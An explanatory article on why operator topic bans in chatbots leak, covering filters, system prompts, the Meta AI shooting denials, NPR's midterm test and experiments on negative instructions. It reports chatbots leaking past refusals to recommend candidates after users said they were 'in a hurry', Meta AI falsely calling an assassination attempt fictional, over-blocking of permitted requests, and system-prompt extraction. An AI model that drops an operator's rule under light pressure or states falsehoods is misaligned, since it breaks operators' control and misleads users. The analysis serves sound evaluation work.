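# Why topic-level refusal instructions leak in deployed chatbots

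## What a topic ban is and where it is enforced

The company that deploys a public chatbot and sets its rules, called the operator, often forbids it to discuss certain subjects, such as an election, a shooting in the news, or a lawsuit the company is fighting. Such a rule, called a topic ban, covers a named subject whatever the user's purpose in raising it. It applies to one product, so another company's chatbot may discuss the same subject freely even if both run on the same language model. Some operators train their own model, while others rent one from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and add their own instructions. Topic bans are routine enough that "not talking about politics" is the first example of a guardrail in the description of NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Library*, an open-source toolkit for adding rules to chatbots.

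Bans also fail. A leak is a reply that discusses the banned subject while the ban is in force. An ordinary customer can cause one with an ordinary question, without trying to trick the chatbot.

### Subject and harm

Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous help, and those refusals depend on what the user could do with the answer. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for. A topic ban on shoplifting would cover both requests. Banned topics can also be harmless. A furniture retailer may not want its assistant to give the date of an election, though a news app's assistant should. Nor do the topics have to be serious. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an instruction from OpenAI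 to its coding agent Codex not to talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

Researchers have two names for the ability to follow such rules. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) calls it topic-following. In topic-following, whoever deploys the chatbot writes the rules in plain language, whereas safety training instils behaviours that the developer chose in advance. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "operational safety" for the ability to refuse queries outside an assigned purpose while still accepting those inside it, so even a true and harmless answer can be a failure if the query was outside that purpose.

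Lei and colleagues go further, arguing that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question is out of its operator's control and may be open to the kind of costly error that made Air Canada liable for its chatbot. The analogy is loose, because Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, a topic an airline's chatbot is supposed to discuss. The case gives operators good reason to worry about what their chatbots tell people, but it is weak evidence that straying off topic predicts more serious errors.

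### Why operators want bans

Elections are the obvious current case. Just before the US midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates, neither of which benefits a retailer. Breaking news carries a further risk because a model's own knowledge ends with its training data, so a confident answer about yesterday's shooting may have no factual basis.

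Other bans come from legal caution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline that tells its assistant, "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." The instruction looks perverse out of context, but they note that a new employee would guess that the airline does not want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. A bank may want its assistant to avoid investment advice for similar reasons. Companies also ban topics to protect their brand. In one of OpenAI's examples, a store tells its assistant not to bring up other stores, and to steer customers who ask about them back to its own products.

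And some operators just want the chatbot to do its job. Sreedhar and colleagues describe a customer who books a flight through a chatbot, then asks it how to get a pilot's licence. The answer would hurt nobody, but the airline is paying for an assistant that books flights.

Developers' written policies favour the operator on topic bans. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to follow a restrictive instruction whenever a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, stated or not, and to require more justification only as the potential for harm rises. "Don't talk about the election" would easily meet that standard. So when a model trained on such a policy leaks, it is usually not because its developer wanted it to ignore the operator.

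### The path of one message

Suppose a furniture retailer runs an assistant for orders, products and returns. Before an election, the retailer adds "Do not discuss the election" to the system prompt, the text an operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. A customer then types, "Who is ahead in the governor's race?"

An input filter may check the message first. A filter is a separate program or model that checks messages or replies and can block them; vendors also call it a classifier or a guardrail. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in production at Uber that checks every request this way before it reaches the model. The operator controls this step, often through a vendor's product. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets the operator list up to 30 topics, each with a name, a definition of at most 200 characters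 and up to five sample phrases (AWS, *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*). When the filter detects a match, the customer gets a fixed message that the operator wrote. The operator can also set the filter to report matches without blocking anything.

If the message gets through, the software assembles the text the model will read. OpenAI describes this input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source: OpenAI itself, the "developer" (its word for the operator), the user, the model (for its earlier replies), or a tool such as a search engine. The list includes the retailer's ban and the customer's question. OpenAI may also add messages that outrank the retailer's and that the retailer may never see. The software then converts the whole list into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

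Many assistants also use retrieval, which fetches web pages or documents and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. For the retailer, these might be product pages and store notices, including one about shorter opening hours on Election Day. The retailer chooses where to search, but other people may have written the results. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* includes a check at this point, which can drop a document before the model reads it. Without that check, the notice brings the banned subject into the model's input even if the customer never raised it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to treat retrieved text as information, not as commands, which guards against instructions in a web page but doesn't keep the page's facts out of the reply.

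To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next in the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. Some models first use the same process to write a reasoning trace, working text that the customer usually does not see. The retailer's line makes a polite refusal more likely and a sentence about polls less likely, but the model never looks up "election" in a table of forbidden subjects. The customer's question has the opposite effect on those probabilities, and the notice about opening hours might too.

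Developers try to give the operator's instruction extra weight by training models on an instruction hierarchy, the rule that the system prompt outranks the user when the two conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls its version a chain of command, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the ranking in the August 2026 revision. But models learn this ranking from examples, as they learn everything else, and OpenAI said in the 2025 text that its production models did not yet fully match the document.

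A developer can also build a ban into the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The model can then refuse a subject without any instruction in the prompt. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) studies two such models: Tulu-3, whose list of trained refusals is known, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which avoids topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Whoever trains the model controls this kind of ban, and a retailer that rents the model gets the ban with it.

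The output filter comes last and checks the finished reply before the customer sees it. The operator sets this filter too. NVIDIA says input and output checks are the most common types and places topic control at the input. If the topic is checked only at the input, a customer can still ask about opening hours and get a reply about the election.

A filter and a system prompt therefore fail in different ways. A filter makes its own decision, and the customer never sees a reply it blocks, regardless of the model's confidence. Filters make mistakes in both directions, but the customer's wording cannot override a decision the filter has already made. The line in the system prompt is not final in this way, because it is only more text for the model to weigh.

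### Deny-lists and allow-lists

The retailer's rule, "Do not discuss the election", is a deny-list, which names forbidden topics and allows everything else. The retailer could instead have used an allow-list, such as "Discuss only orders, products and returns", which excludes the election without mentioning it. OpenAI's example of an allow-list is a recipe app whose instructions describe the assistant as providing recipes and culinary advice and don't mention other topics. OpenAI expects the model to decline a request for sports news because the request goes against the spirit of those instructions.

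Some topic filters work only as deny-lists. AWS, for example, tells operators not to define a denied topic by exception, as in "All contents except medical information". It also tells them not to use a denied topic to catch names, so a retailer that wanted to block every mention of a particular candidate would need a separate word filter.

Pal and colleagues compared the two forms by giving the same filter model different descriptions of what to let through. They built a test of 2,180 messages, nearly all synthetic, for four kinds of assistant (office work, Slack, banking and travel).

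| What the filter model received | Share of out-of-scope messages it caught |
|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3% |
| An allow-list | 83.3% |
| The allow-list, reworded after a study of its errors | 93.5% |
| A deny-list alone | 14.5% |

Adding the deny-list to the reworded allow-list made things worse for legitimate users, raising the share of proper requests blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%.

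The 14.5% shows how few out-of-scope messages a list of forbidden things covers, not how well a filter catches a subject on its list, such as the election. The deny-list in this test mostly described attacks, while the out-of-scope messages were often sensible requests meant for a different assistant, such as a banking question put to a travel agent.

Still, the comparison favours the allow-list for a retailer, whose legitimate business can be described in a sentence. But nobody can list every legitimate request in advance, and Pal and colleagues warn that an incomplete allow-list turns real customers away. An allow-list is hardly an option for a general-purpose chatbot, because a company that wants its assistant to discuss nearly everything except the election has to name the election as a banned topic.

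### Leaks, leak rate and over-blocking

The leak rate is the share of messages on the banned subject that get a leaking reply. Over-blocking is the opposite error, refusing messages on other subjects. For example, the retailer's assistant over-blocks if it refuses to answer a customer who asks, "Which of these two sofas gets your vote?"

An operator needs to measure both the leak rate and the over-blocking rate, because an assistant that refused every message would have a leak rate of zero. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 messages in a week, 200 of them about the election. If it discusses the election in 14 of its replies to those 200, the leak rate is 7%. If it also refuses 98 of the other 9,800, the over-blocking rate is 1%, but that is seven times as many messages as leaked.

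The leak rate also misses leaks that the customer didn't prompt. If a customer asks about delivery times and the assistant volunteers a remark about the governor's race, that leak isn't counted because the customer's message wasn't about the election.

Leaks come in four kinds, and they matter to an operator for different reasons. Here is what each might look like in reply to the question about the governor's race:

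| Kind of leak | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Full answer | "The latest polls put the incumbent four points ahead." |
| Passing mention | "I can't go into that, though it does look close! Can I help with an order?" |
| False denial | "There is no governor's race this year." |
| Disclosure of the ban | "My instructions tell me not to discuss the election." |

The false denial is arguably the worst of these, because the retailer wanted silence and got a false statement about an election under its own name. But the ban is not always to blame. A model may also deny an event that happened after its training data ended, and Anthropic evidently expects this. It suspended two models in June 2026, after the training data for Claude Opus 5 ended. That model's system prompt, which Willison reproduces, includes a notice about the suspension, with an instruction to confirm it if asked and not to deny it.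 Before blaming a ban for a false denial, it is worth checking what the same model answers without the ban.

Disclosure is harder to classify because it resembles a good refusal. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude always to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even when it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere. "I can't discuss the election here" meets that standard and is not a leak. "My instructions tell me not to" reveals that somebody wrote a rule. Some retailers might not mind that at all, but one with a lawsuit it would rather not draw attention to might mind a great deal, so it makes sense to count disclosures separately from the other three.

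All four differ from extraction, in which a user gets the chatbot to reproduce its system prompt. People often call extraction a "prompt leak", which invites confusion. In July 2025, Willison extracted the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode, a tutoring feature, by asking for it in several ways, and he got the same text each time. Extracting the retailer's prompt would reveal the exact wording of the ban but perhaps nothing about the governor's race. The chatbot can also leak without revealing its prompt, for example by telling a customer that the incumbent is four points ahead.

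## What happened when chatbots were told to avoid elections and breaking news

On July 13, 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Meta then stopped Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook Messenger and Meta's other apps, from discussing the shooting. Companies rarely announce topic bans, but Meta confirmed this one after users complained. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Joel Kaplan, then Meta's vice president of global policy, wrote of Meta AI that the company had "programmed it to simply not answer questions" about the attempted assassination and to give a generic response instead. He said Meta wanted to avoid giving out false information while the facts were still confused. He did not say whether Meta had used a filter, a line in the system prompt or something else.

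### When Meta AI denied the shooting

Many users got the refusal Meta intended, but others got a reply denying that the shooting had happened. Such a denial is a leak if the chatbot gave it before Meta lifted the ban, and an ordinary error if it came afterward.

Business Insider's *Meta's AI claimed the Trump assassination attempt didn't happen* (2024) says the assistant refused to answer for weeks and produced the denials after Meta updated it to respond. Engadget's *Meta explains why its AI claimed Trump's assassination attempt didn't happen* gives the same order. Both reports rely on Kaplan's statement, which is ambiguous. After describing the ban and the update, he wrote that in a "small number of cases" Meta AI "continued to provide incorrect answers", including denials. That could refer to replies after the update, but "continued" suggests that some wrong answers came before it.

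The screenshots are better evidence. Cercone and Swann (2024), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describe two that users posted on X on July 28. In one, a user asks about the assassination attempt on Trump, and the chatbot replies "I can't assist with that" and adds that its information may not always be up to date. In the other, a user asks why there is rich information about Kamala Harris's campaign but not about the attempt. The chatbot replies that the attempt "is a fictional event", whereas the campaign is real.

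Both screenshots mention Harris's campaign, which she announced on July 21, so both exchanges took place between July 21 and July 28. In one of them, the ban was plainly working. On July 29, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Supporters Say Big Tech Is Censoring News*, a Meta spokesperson said the company was still "in the process of implementing a fix". The "fictional event" reply was therefore probably a leak. However, Meta may have lifted the ban for some users before others, in which case the two people could have been talking to different versions of the assistant.

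It is less clear whether the ban caused the most widely quoted denial. The New York Post reported on July 29 that it had asked, "Was the Trump assassination fictional?" and that Meta AI had replied, "There was no real assassination attempt on Donald Trump." Gizmodo blamed the question, since Trump survived, but the reply denied even an attempt, which is false however one reads the question. When Gizmodo asked whether the attempt was real, it got an accurate summary, and three PolitiFact staff members also got summaries on July 29 and 30. The ban had evidently ended for at least some users by then, so the reply to the Post may have been an ordinary error.

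Kaplan attributed the denials to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. This explanation is believable because similar errors turned up where nobody has reported a ban. One of the PolitiFact testers was told that Harris had not announced a run for president. Širovnik (2024), at the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts, cites a Business Insider test in which ChatGPT found "no evidence or credible reports" that anyone had nearly assassinated Trump in Butler. The ban therefore may not have caused the denials, although it was supposed to prevent them and probably failed to do so in at least one case.

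Meta described how often this happened only as a "small number of cases." Without the number of people who asked about the shooting, nobody outside the company can calculate a leak rate.

The refusals also looked like favouritism to Trump's supporters. Meta AI described Harris's campaign in detail but responded that it lacked current information about a shooting that had happened eight days before she entered the race. On July 30, Trump urged his supporters to "go after Meta and Google". Kaplan denied any bias but conceded that Meta should have updated the answers sooner. In August, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, quoted Kaplan's denial in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg and demanded documents on how Meta designs and manages the chatbot (*Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship*, 2024).

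### Google's restriction on election answers

Google had already restricted a much larger subject when it announced in December 2023 that it would limit Gemini's responses to election-related queries. In March 2024, Field reported in CNBC's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* that the restriction was live in the United States and India. Google's stated reason was "an abundance of caution". During 2024, Google extended election restrictions to other AI products, including AI Overviews in search results, YouTube live chat summaries, and image generation in Gemini.

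When users asked about an election in any country, Gemini replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and suggested trying Google Search, according to 9to5Google. Like Meta's refusal, this reply presented a company's decision as a limit on the chatbot's abilities.

Google also told reporters that it was not blocking every election-related query, but 9to5Google's report gives no examples of queries it allowed. This makes leaks hard to identify from outside the company. If Gemini answered a question about voter registration in 2024, the restriction might have failed, or Google might have meant to let that question through.

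By September 2026 Google was supplying election information through some of the same products. According to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), the nonprofit collects the locations of polling places, early voting sites and drop-off points from state and local officials and provides them to Google. They were to appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, and "soon" in the Gemini app. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), who runs trust and safety at Google, adds registration deadlines and live results from the Associated Press, but neither repeats nor withdraws the 2024 restriction. Google has clearly changed its approach to questions about how and where to vote, but a test NPR ran that autumn suggests it may have changed less on questions about whom to vote for.

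### Voting advice before the 2026 midterms

On November 2, 2026, the day before the midterm elections, NPR reported on its test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the reporters posed as three voters and asked about five kinds of New York race, from governor down to state assembly. The voters were a liberal in Brooklyn who cared most about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations.

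All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative. None did so for the independent, so NPR got lists for eight of the fifteen combinations of chatbot and voter. The independent's results probably differed because views on abortion or guns point to one party in New York, while worry about prices does not.

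Grok's replies were the most awkward. It first said, "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for", then gave "a simple, quick list" after a follow-up. Researchers running a separate study of voting questions call such answers "leaky refusals".

These were leaks only if the chatbots had been told to avoid the topics. A chatbot saying "I can't" does not establish that, because a model can produce those words without any such rule. The companies' published positions are a better guide to whether a rule existed.

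| Chatbot | What the company has said about recommending candidates | Lists given to NPR |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Answers should be objective by default; no stated rule against recommendations | For two of three voters |
| Claude | Answers should not steer people toward a viewpoint; no explicit rule against recommendations | For two of three voters |
| Grok | No published midterm policy and no reply to NPR | For two of three voters |
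| Meta AI | Only a general statement to NPR about spending on safety and security | For two of three voters |
| Gemini | A midterm policy that does not address recommendations | None |

This evidence doesn't establish that any of the eight lists is a leak. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans users from producing campaign messages at scale and commits the company to keeping ChatGPT politically neutral, but a voter who asks for candidates matching her own views isn't running a campaign. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told NPR that "if there is indeed a rule" against recommending candidates, it has to work every time.

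Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that political answers should help people reach their own conclusions "rather than steer them toward a particular viewpoint", and that Claude's system prompt on Claude.ai includes explicit instructions on neutrality. A company spokesperson told NPR that Claude's two lists were framed as responses to the criteria in the prompts. That is a fair defence of a list of candidates who support abortion rights, which is closer to a sorted table than to an endorsement. But the spokesperson also said Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, so the company evidently thought those responses needed fixing.

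The defence works less well for a case that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July. A liberal voter named Taylor was deciding how to vote for mayor of Los Angeles. According to the paper, Anthropic trains Claude to avoid political questions that could expose biases, so she rephrased her request to ask for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and then recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. Taylor wanted to stop a Republican candidate, and Claude treated this as a tactical problem with a best answer. The recommendation would break a rule against endorsements, but Anthropic's published policy contains no such rule, so the Inquirer's description of Claude's training is the main reason to suspect a leak.

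OpenAI objected that NPR's experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. NPR did push the chatbot, but it's normal for a customer to mention being in a hurry, and Taylor wasn't testing anything. An article in Tech Policy Press likewise reports that ChatGPT and Claude often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway.

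Anthropic replied that, in a sample from one week in September 2026, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. The figure doesn't show how often Claude answered with a name.

For the furniture retailer with "Do not discuss the election" in its system prompt, all eight lists would clearly be leaks. A test that sent only one message per conversation would have missed them all, because all five chatbots refused at first.

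### Wrong answers about voting

NPR's report also covered chatbots that got voting rules wrong, but those errors weren't failures to refuse, because the big developers now want their chatbots to answer questions about deadlines and polling places.

These errors are common, but the rates vary widely between studies. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools in October 2026. *Bot Mutiny* reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) described a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reported error rates of 6.9%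 for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in its first round of tests, in late 2025. Its main round, in early 2026, found no verifiable errors in either, though many answers were incomplete.

The gap comes partly from differences in the questions. States United asked routine questions about registering and voting, while Forum AI's election questions were part of a set of more than 3,100 on politics and world affairs. The choice of chatbot also matters, since in the October data Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

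Anthropic disputed the result because some of the testing went through the company's API, which software developers use to reach the model directly, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. That may settle the matter for voting deadlines, but the objection still matters for anyone testing a ban. A ban that exists only in a consumer app's system prompt is absent when a tester uses the API, so discussing the subject there wouldn't be a leak.

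*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, avoids this problem by testing the default consumer models of six developers. Each model answered 20 questions about each of ten states in both English and Spanish, for 400 responses per model. For each state, 15 were ordinary voter questions and five concerned past controversies or disputed claims. But the study measures the quality of answers. Measuring leaks would require a known ban and a count of the replies that broke it.

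Still, the errors explain why a cautious company would ban the topic. An assistant that refuses to discuss registration deadlines cannot give anyone the wrong one. Google chose this approach in 2024, although it also meant sending users elsewhere for answers the assistant would have gotten right.

### Why breaking news is the hardest subject to ban

Breaking news adds a difficulty that an election date or a rival store doesn't, because the model's weights contain nothing about the event. A developer could fine-tune the model to refuse the subject, but gathering examples, training on them and testing the result is slow for a story that broke this morning. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on the system prompt and filters.

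What the model knows about a subject also affects how a ban on it leaks. If the subject is old, the user will often get a true answer, because the model learned the facts in training. If it is a new event and the model has no search results about it, the model can draw only on training data that contains no record of the event. The leak is then most likely to be a false denial, which is what Meta AI produced. Asking the model why it has said so little probably makes this worse. One user asked why there was so little about the shooting, and "it is fictional" is a plausible explanation when the training data doesn't include the event.

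Operators also have little time to write a rule for breaking news. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* found screenshots, apparently from around the day of the shooting, in which Meta AI said it had searched for news about Trump and found nothing about an attempt "on him today". People were asking almost at once. On the first evening, an operator has to write the rule before it has seen many real questions, so it can only guess at the sample phrases for a filter like AWS's.

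A rule written in a hurry can also stay in force after the reason for it has passed. On July 13, confusion about the basic facts was a good reason for Meta AI not to answer. Users were still posting its refusals two weeks later, when that reason had become weak.

Meanwhile, the subject keeps changing. The topic of the shooting at the Trump rally soon expanded to include Butler, the gunman's name, the wound to Trump's ear and the conduct of the Secret Service, then a doctored photo of smiling agents, and finally the chatbot's own refusal to talk about any of this. Whether a ban on the shooting covers questions about the refusal depends on how the ban is worded. Elections change just as fast. An operator who listed the candidates on July 13, 2024, would have had to add Harris eight days later, when she entered the race.

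Google had a related problem with autocomplete, which suggests searches as a user types. Before the rally, it already had protections against suggesting searches about political violence. Afterwards, these kept the real assassination attempt on Trump out of the suggestions. In a public statement quoted by Cercone and Swann, Google said the systems "were out of date". Autocomplete isn't a chatbot, but this was a familiar kind of over-blocking, in which a rule from before the event kept suppressing a real and important subject.

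Finally, retrieval can bring the banned story into the conversation. In the first hours after the story breaks, a search may find little. Širovnik attributes this to a data void, a term Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced in 2018 for queries on which a search engine has little good material and so returns poor or misleading pages. Within a day or two, an assistant that searches the web will find hundreds of articles on the subject it is supposed to avoid.

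In its own tests, Anthropic asked two Claude models more than 600 questions about the midterms, on subjects such as candidates, polling and key races. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic considers this a success because it wants Claude to answer with current information. If an operator banned the election as a topic but left search on, similar behaviour would put fresh election coverage into the model's input on nearly every relevant question, alongside the instruction not to discuss it. That coverage may not be neutral. Bot Mutiny reports that all the platforms in the October study commonly cited betting markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi when asked who was winning a race, and that campaigns are now writing web pages hoping chatbots will repeat them.

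To switch search off for a banned subject, the software must first recognise the subject, and retrieved text can disrupt the filters that might do this. If search is switched off successfully, the model relies on its training data, which doesn't include the event. This makes it harder for the model to talk about the news, but also makes it more likely to falsely deny the event if the ban fails.

### Stating the fact instead

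Anthropic told Claude about one news event that its training data did not cover, rather than telling it to avoid the subject. The Claude Opus 5 system prompt that Willison reproduced includes a notice about two suspended models. Anthropic identifies them as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the suspension followed a US government export control directive.

Meta could have tried the same thing in July 2024. A notice might have read, "On July 13, 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Trump survived. Details are still emerging, so refer users to news reports." Those facts were established within hours, even though the motive and much else remained unclear. The model would then have had the basic facts when the user asked why there was so little information.

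Such a notice avoids several of the problems that make silence hard to enforce. It fills a gap in the model's knowledge that a ban leaves open, and it agrees with any accurate reports a search returns. Judging exactly when it applies also matters less, because a model that mentions the notice unnecessarily has only told the user something true. A model that misjudges where a ban applies either leaks or refuses needlessly.

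None of this proves that notices work well in practice. Willison's copy shows only what Anthropic wrote, and measuring how often the notice prevents a denial would take repeated tests with and without it. A notice also covers only the event it mentions. When PolitiFact tried Meta AI at the end of July, all three testers got a proper summary of the shooting, but the chatbot also falsely told one of them that Harris wasn't running. Meta had fixed the answer about the shooting, while the model's knowledge of the rest of that month's news remained as unreliable as before. Notices also go out of date. One that named Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate would have been correct on July 20, 2024, and wrong two days later.

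The large companies have moved toward supplying election facts on a bigger scale. ChatGPT now draws on Democracy Works for registration rules and voting locations, and on the Associated Press for vote counts, so OpenAI doesn't have to rewrite a prompt whenever a deadline or result changes. Anthropic shows a banner on Claude.ai that sends people with voting questions to Democracy Works' TurboVote service. The banner appears alongside the model's reply but is separate from it, so users still have a link to the right deadline if the model gets it wrong.

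The furniture retailer could do a little of this. Its system prompt might tell the assistant to say that Election Day is November 3 and that state election offices have the details, and to add nothing more. A customer who asks about voting would then get a true and useful answer, and the model would have a response available other than an opinion on the governor's race. This is still partly a ban, and a persistent customer might get past it, as NPR's reporters got past the refusals they met.

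A notice doesn't help an operator that needs the assistant to stay silent on a topic. If the retailer is being sued, for example, its lawyers may not want the assistant to give even a short, accurate statement of the facts.

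## Why telling a model not to mention something can fail

A retailer that doesn't want its chatbot to mention a lawsuit will probably start by adding "Do not mention the lawsuit" to the system prompt. A negative instruction like this names the topic it forbids, so the word "lawsuit" is in the model's input for every reply, although most customers would never have brought it up. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins has the same drawback. Prompt writers often compare such instructions to telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, and they suspect that a ban can cause the mention it forbids.

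Experiments on single words partly support this. A ban sometimes makes the forbidden word more likely, but more often it fails because it lowers the word's probability too little. These experiments mostly don't test the ways a ban on a subject differs from a ban on a word.

### "Do not say Paris"

Asked "What is the capital of France?", a model will almost certainly answer "Paris". If the prompt adds "Do not say Paris", the instruction makes that answer less likely, but the question still makes it more likely.

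The model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The chance of Paris depends on its lead over all other possible answers combined, measured as the natural logarithm of its odds. A lead of 0 means a 50% chance, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Suppose Paris starts with a lead of 3 and the instruction lowers it by 2. Paris still leads by 1, which is a 73% chance, so the model will usually say it. To get Paris down to 1%, the instruction would have to lower the lead by about 7.6 instead of 2.

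If a word had only a 5% chance before the instruction, the same push of 2 lowers its log-odds from about −3 to −5, a chance of 0.7%. An operator testing both bans would conclude that one usually fails and the other nearly always works, even though the instruction was equally strong in each.

The instruction also contains the word "Paris", and language models tend to reuse words that have recently appeared in their text. If this effect, called priming, is stronger than the effect of "do not say", the instruction makes the model more likely to say "Paris" than it would be with no instruction.

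### How the pull of a word predicts failure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this contest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The paper appeared in January 2026, and in November Rana reran every experiment to correct errors in the first version. The figures here are the corrected ones.

The test used 2,500 prompts, each with one expected word. Some were idioms missing their last word ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the ..."), some were about facts such as the chemical symbol for gold, and others were common-sense questions or prompts that another AI model wrote around a chosen word. Rana told the model not to use the expected word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

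Rana's measure of the pull is semantic pressure, written P₀. It is the probability that the model gives the forbidden word as its answer when there is no ban. The calculation adds up the different ways of writing the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", and counts only complete words, so "Parisian" doesn't contribute. Pressure therefore runs from 0 to 1. The fitted formula for the probability p that the model breaks the ban is

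p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

With no pressure, this gives σ(−2.95), or 5%. At a pressure of 0.5 it gives 17%, and at the maximum of 1 it gives 45%. The measured rates were:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
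| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

The formula describes an average, and only loosely. The measured rate hardly changes between the third and fourth rows, although the curve climbs steadily there, and Rana notes that single prompts vary widely around it. The overall trend is still strong, so an operator can usefully check in advance how often the model says the word when no instruction forbids it.

The bottom row also shows that one plain sentence stopped the model more than half the time, even when it was almost certain to say the word.

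### Does naming the word backfire?

To find out what goes wrong, Rana looked at the model's most probable answer to each prompt under the ban. This answer was the forbidden word in 624 cases (failures) and something else in 1,876 (successes).

The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. Because successes were far more common, that amounts to about 170 failures and 240 successes. The increase in the failures looks like the pink elephant effect, but even when the ban raised the word's probability, the model avoided the word more often than not.

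Failures at low pressure typically involved backfiring, but this is almost inevitable, because a word that starts with a probability below 0.2 can hardly become the model's top answer unless its probability rises.

In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but the word was still the most likely one. In the remaining 33%, the ban lowered it by 10 points or less. Most failures therefore resemble the Paris example with a push of 2. Rana compared prompts of equal pressure and found that the ban lowered the word's probability by 63 points less in failures than in successes. Part of that gap follows from the definition, since a prompt counts as a failure only if the word's probability stayed high.

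Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words while computing the next one, and researchers can measure how much weight each earlier word gets. The forbidden word, "Paris", got more weight than the negation, "do not", in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern cannot be what makes a ban fail. The first version of the paper had no figures for successes, and without them the 90% would have looked like strong evidence that the pattern caused the failures.

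Successes and failures did differ in layers 22 to 27, the last six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. On high-pressure prompts, the final layer's feed-forward part added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Without the ban, the two groups were nearly identical. The learned association between France and Paris seems to regain its influence late, after the model has processed the instruction.

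Rana then tested whether these layers cause the difference. Using activation patching, Rana ran the prompt with the ban but replaced the model's internal state at one layer with the state from a run without it. Replacing the state in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. When the model had obeyed the ban, replacing the state at the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 38 points, so that layer held the ban's effect. When the model had failed to obey, the same replacement lowered the probability by up to 15 points, which means the ban had been making the word more likely.

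Priming appears to be the main cause in that result because of how Rana chose the prompts. For the patching test, Rana took equal numbers from each band of pressure, so only a fifth of the test's failures came from the top band, compared with 70% of all failures. This gave extra weight to low-pressure failures, where priming is the usual pattern.

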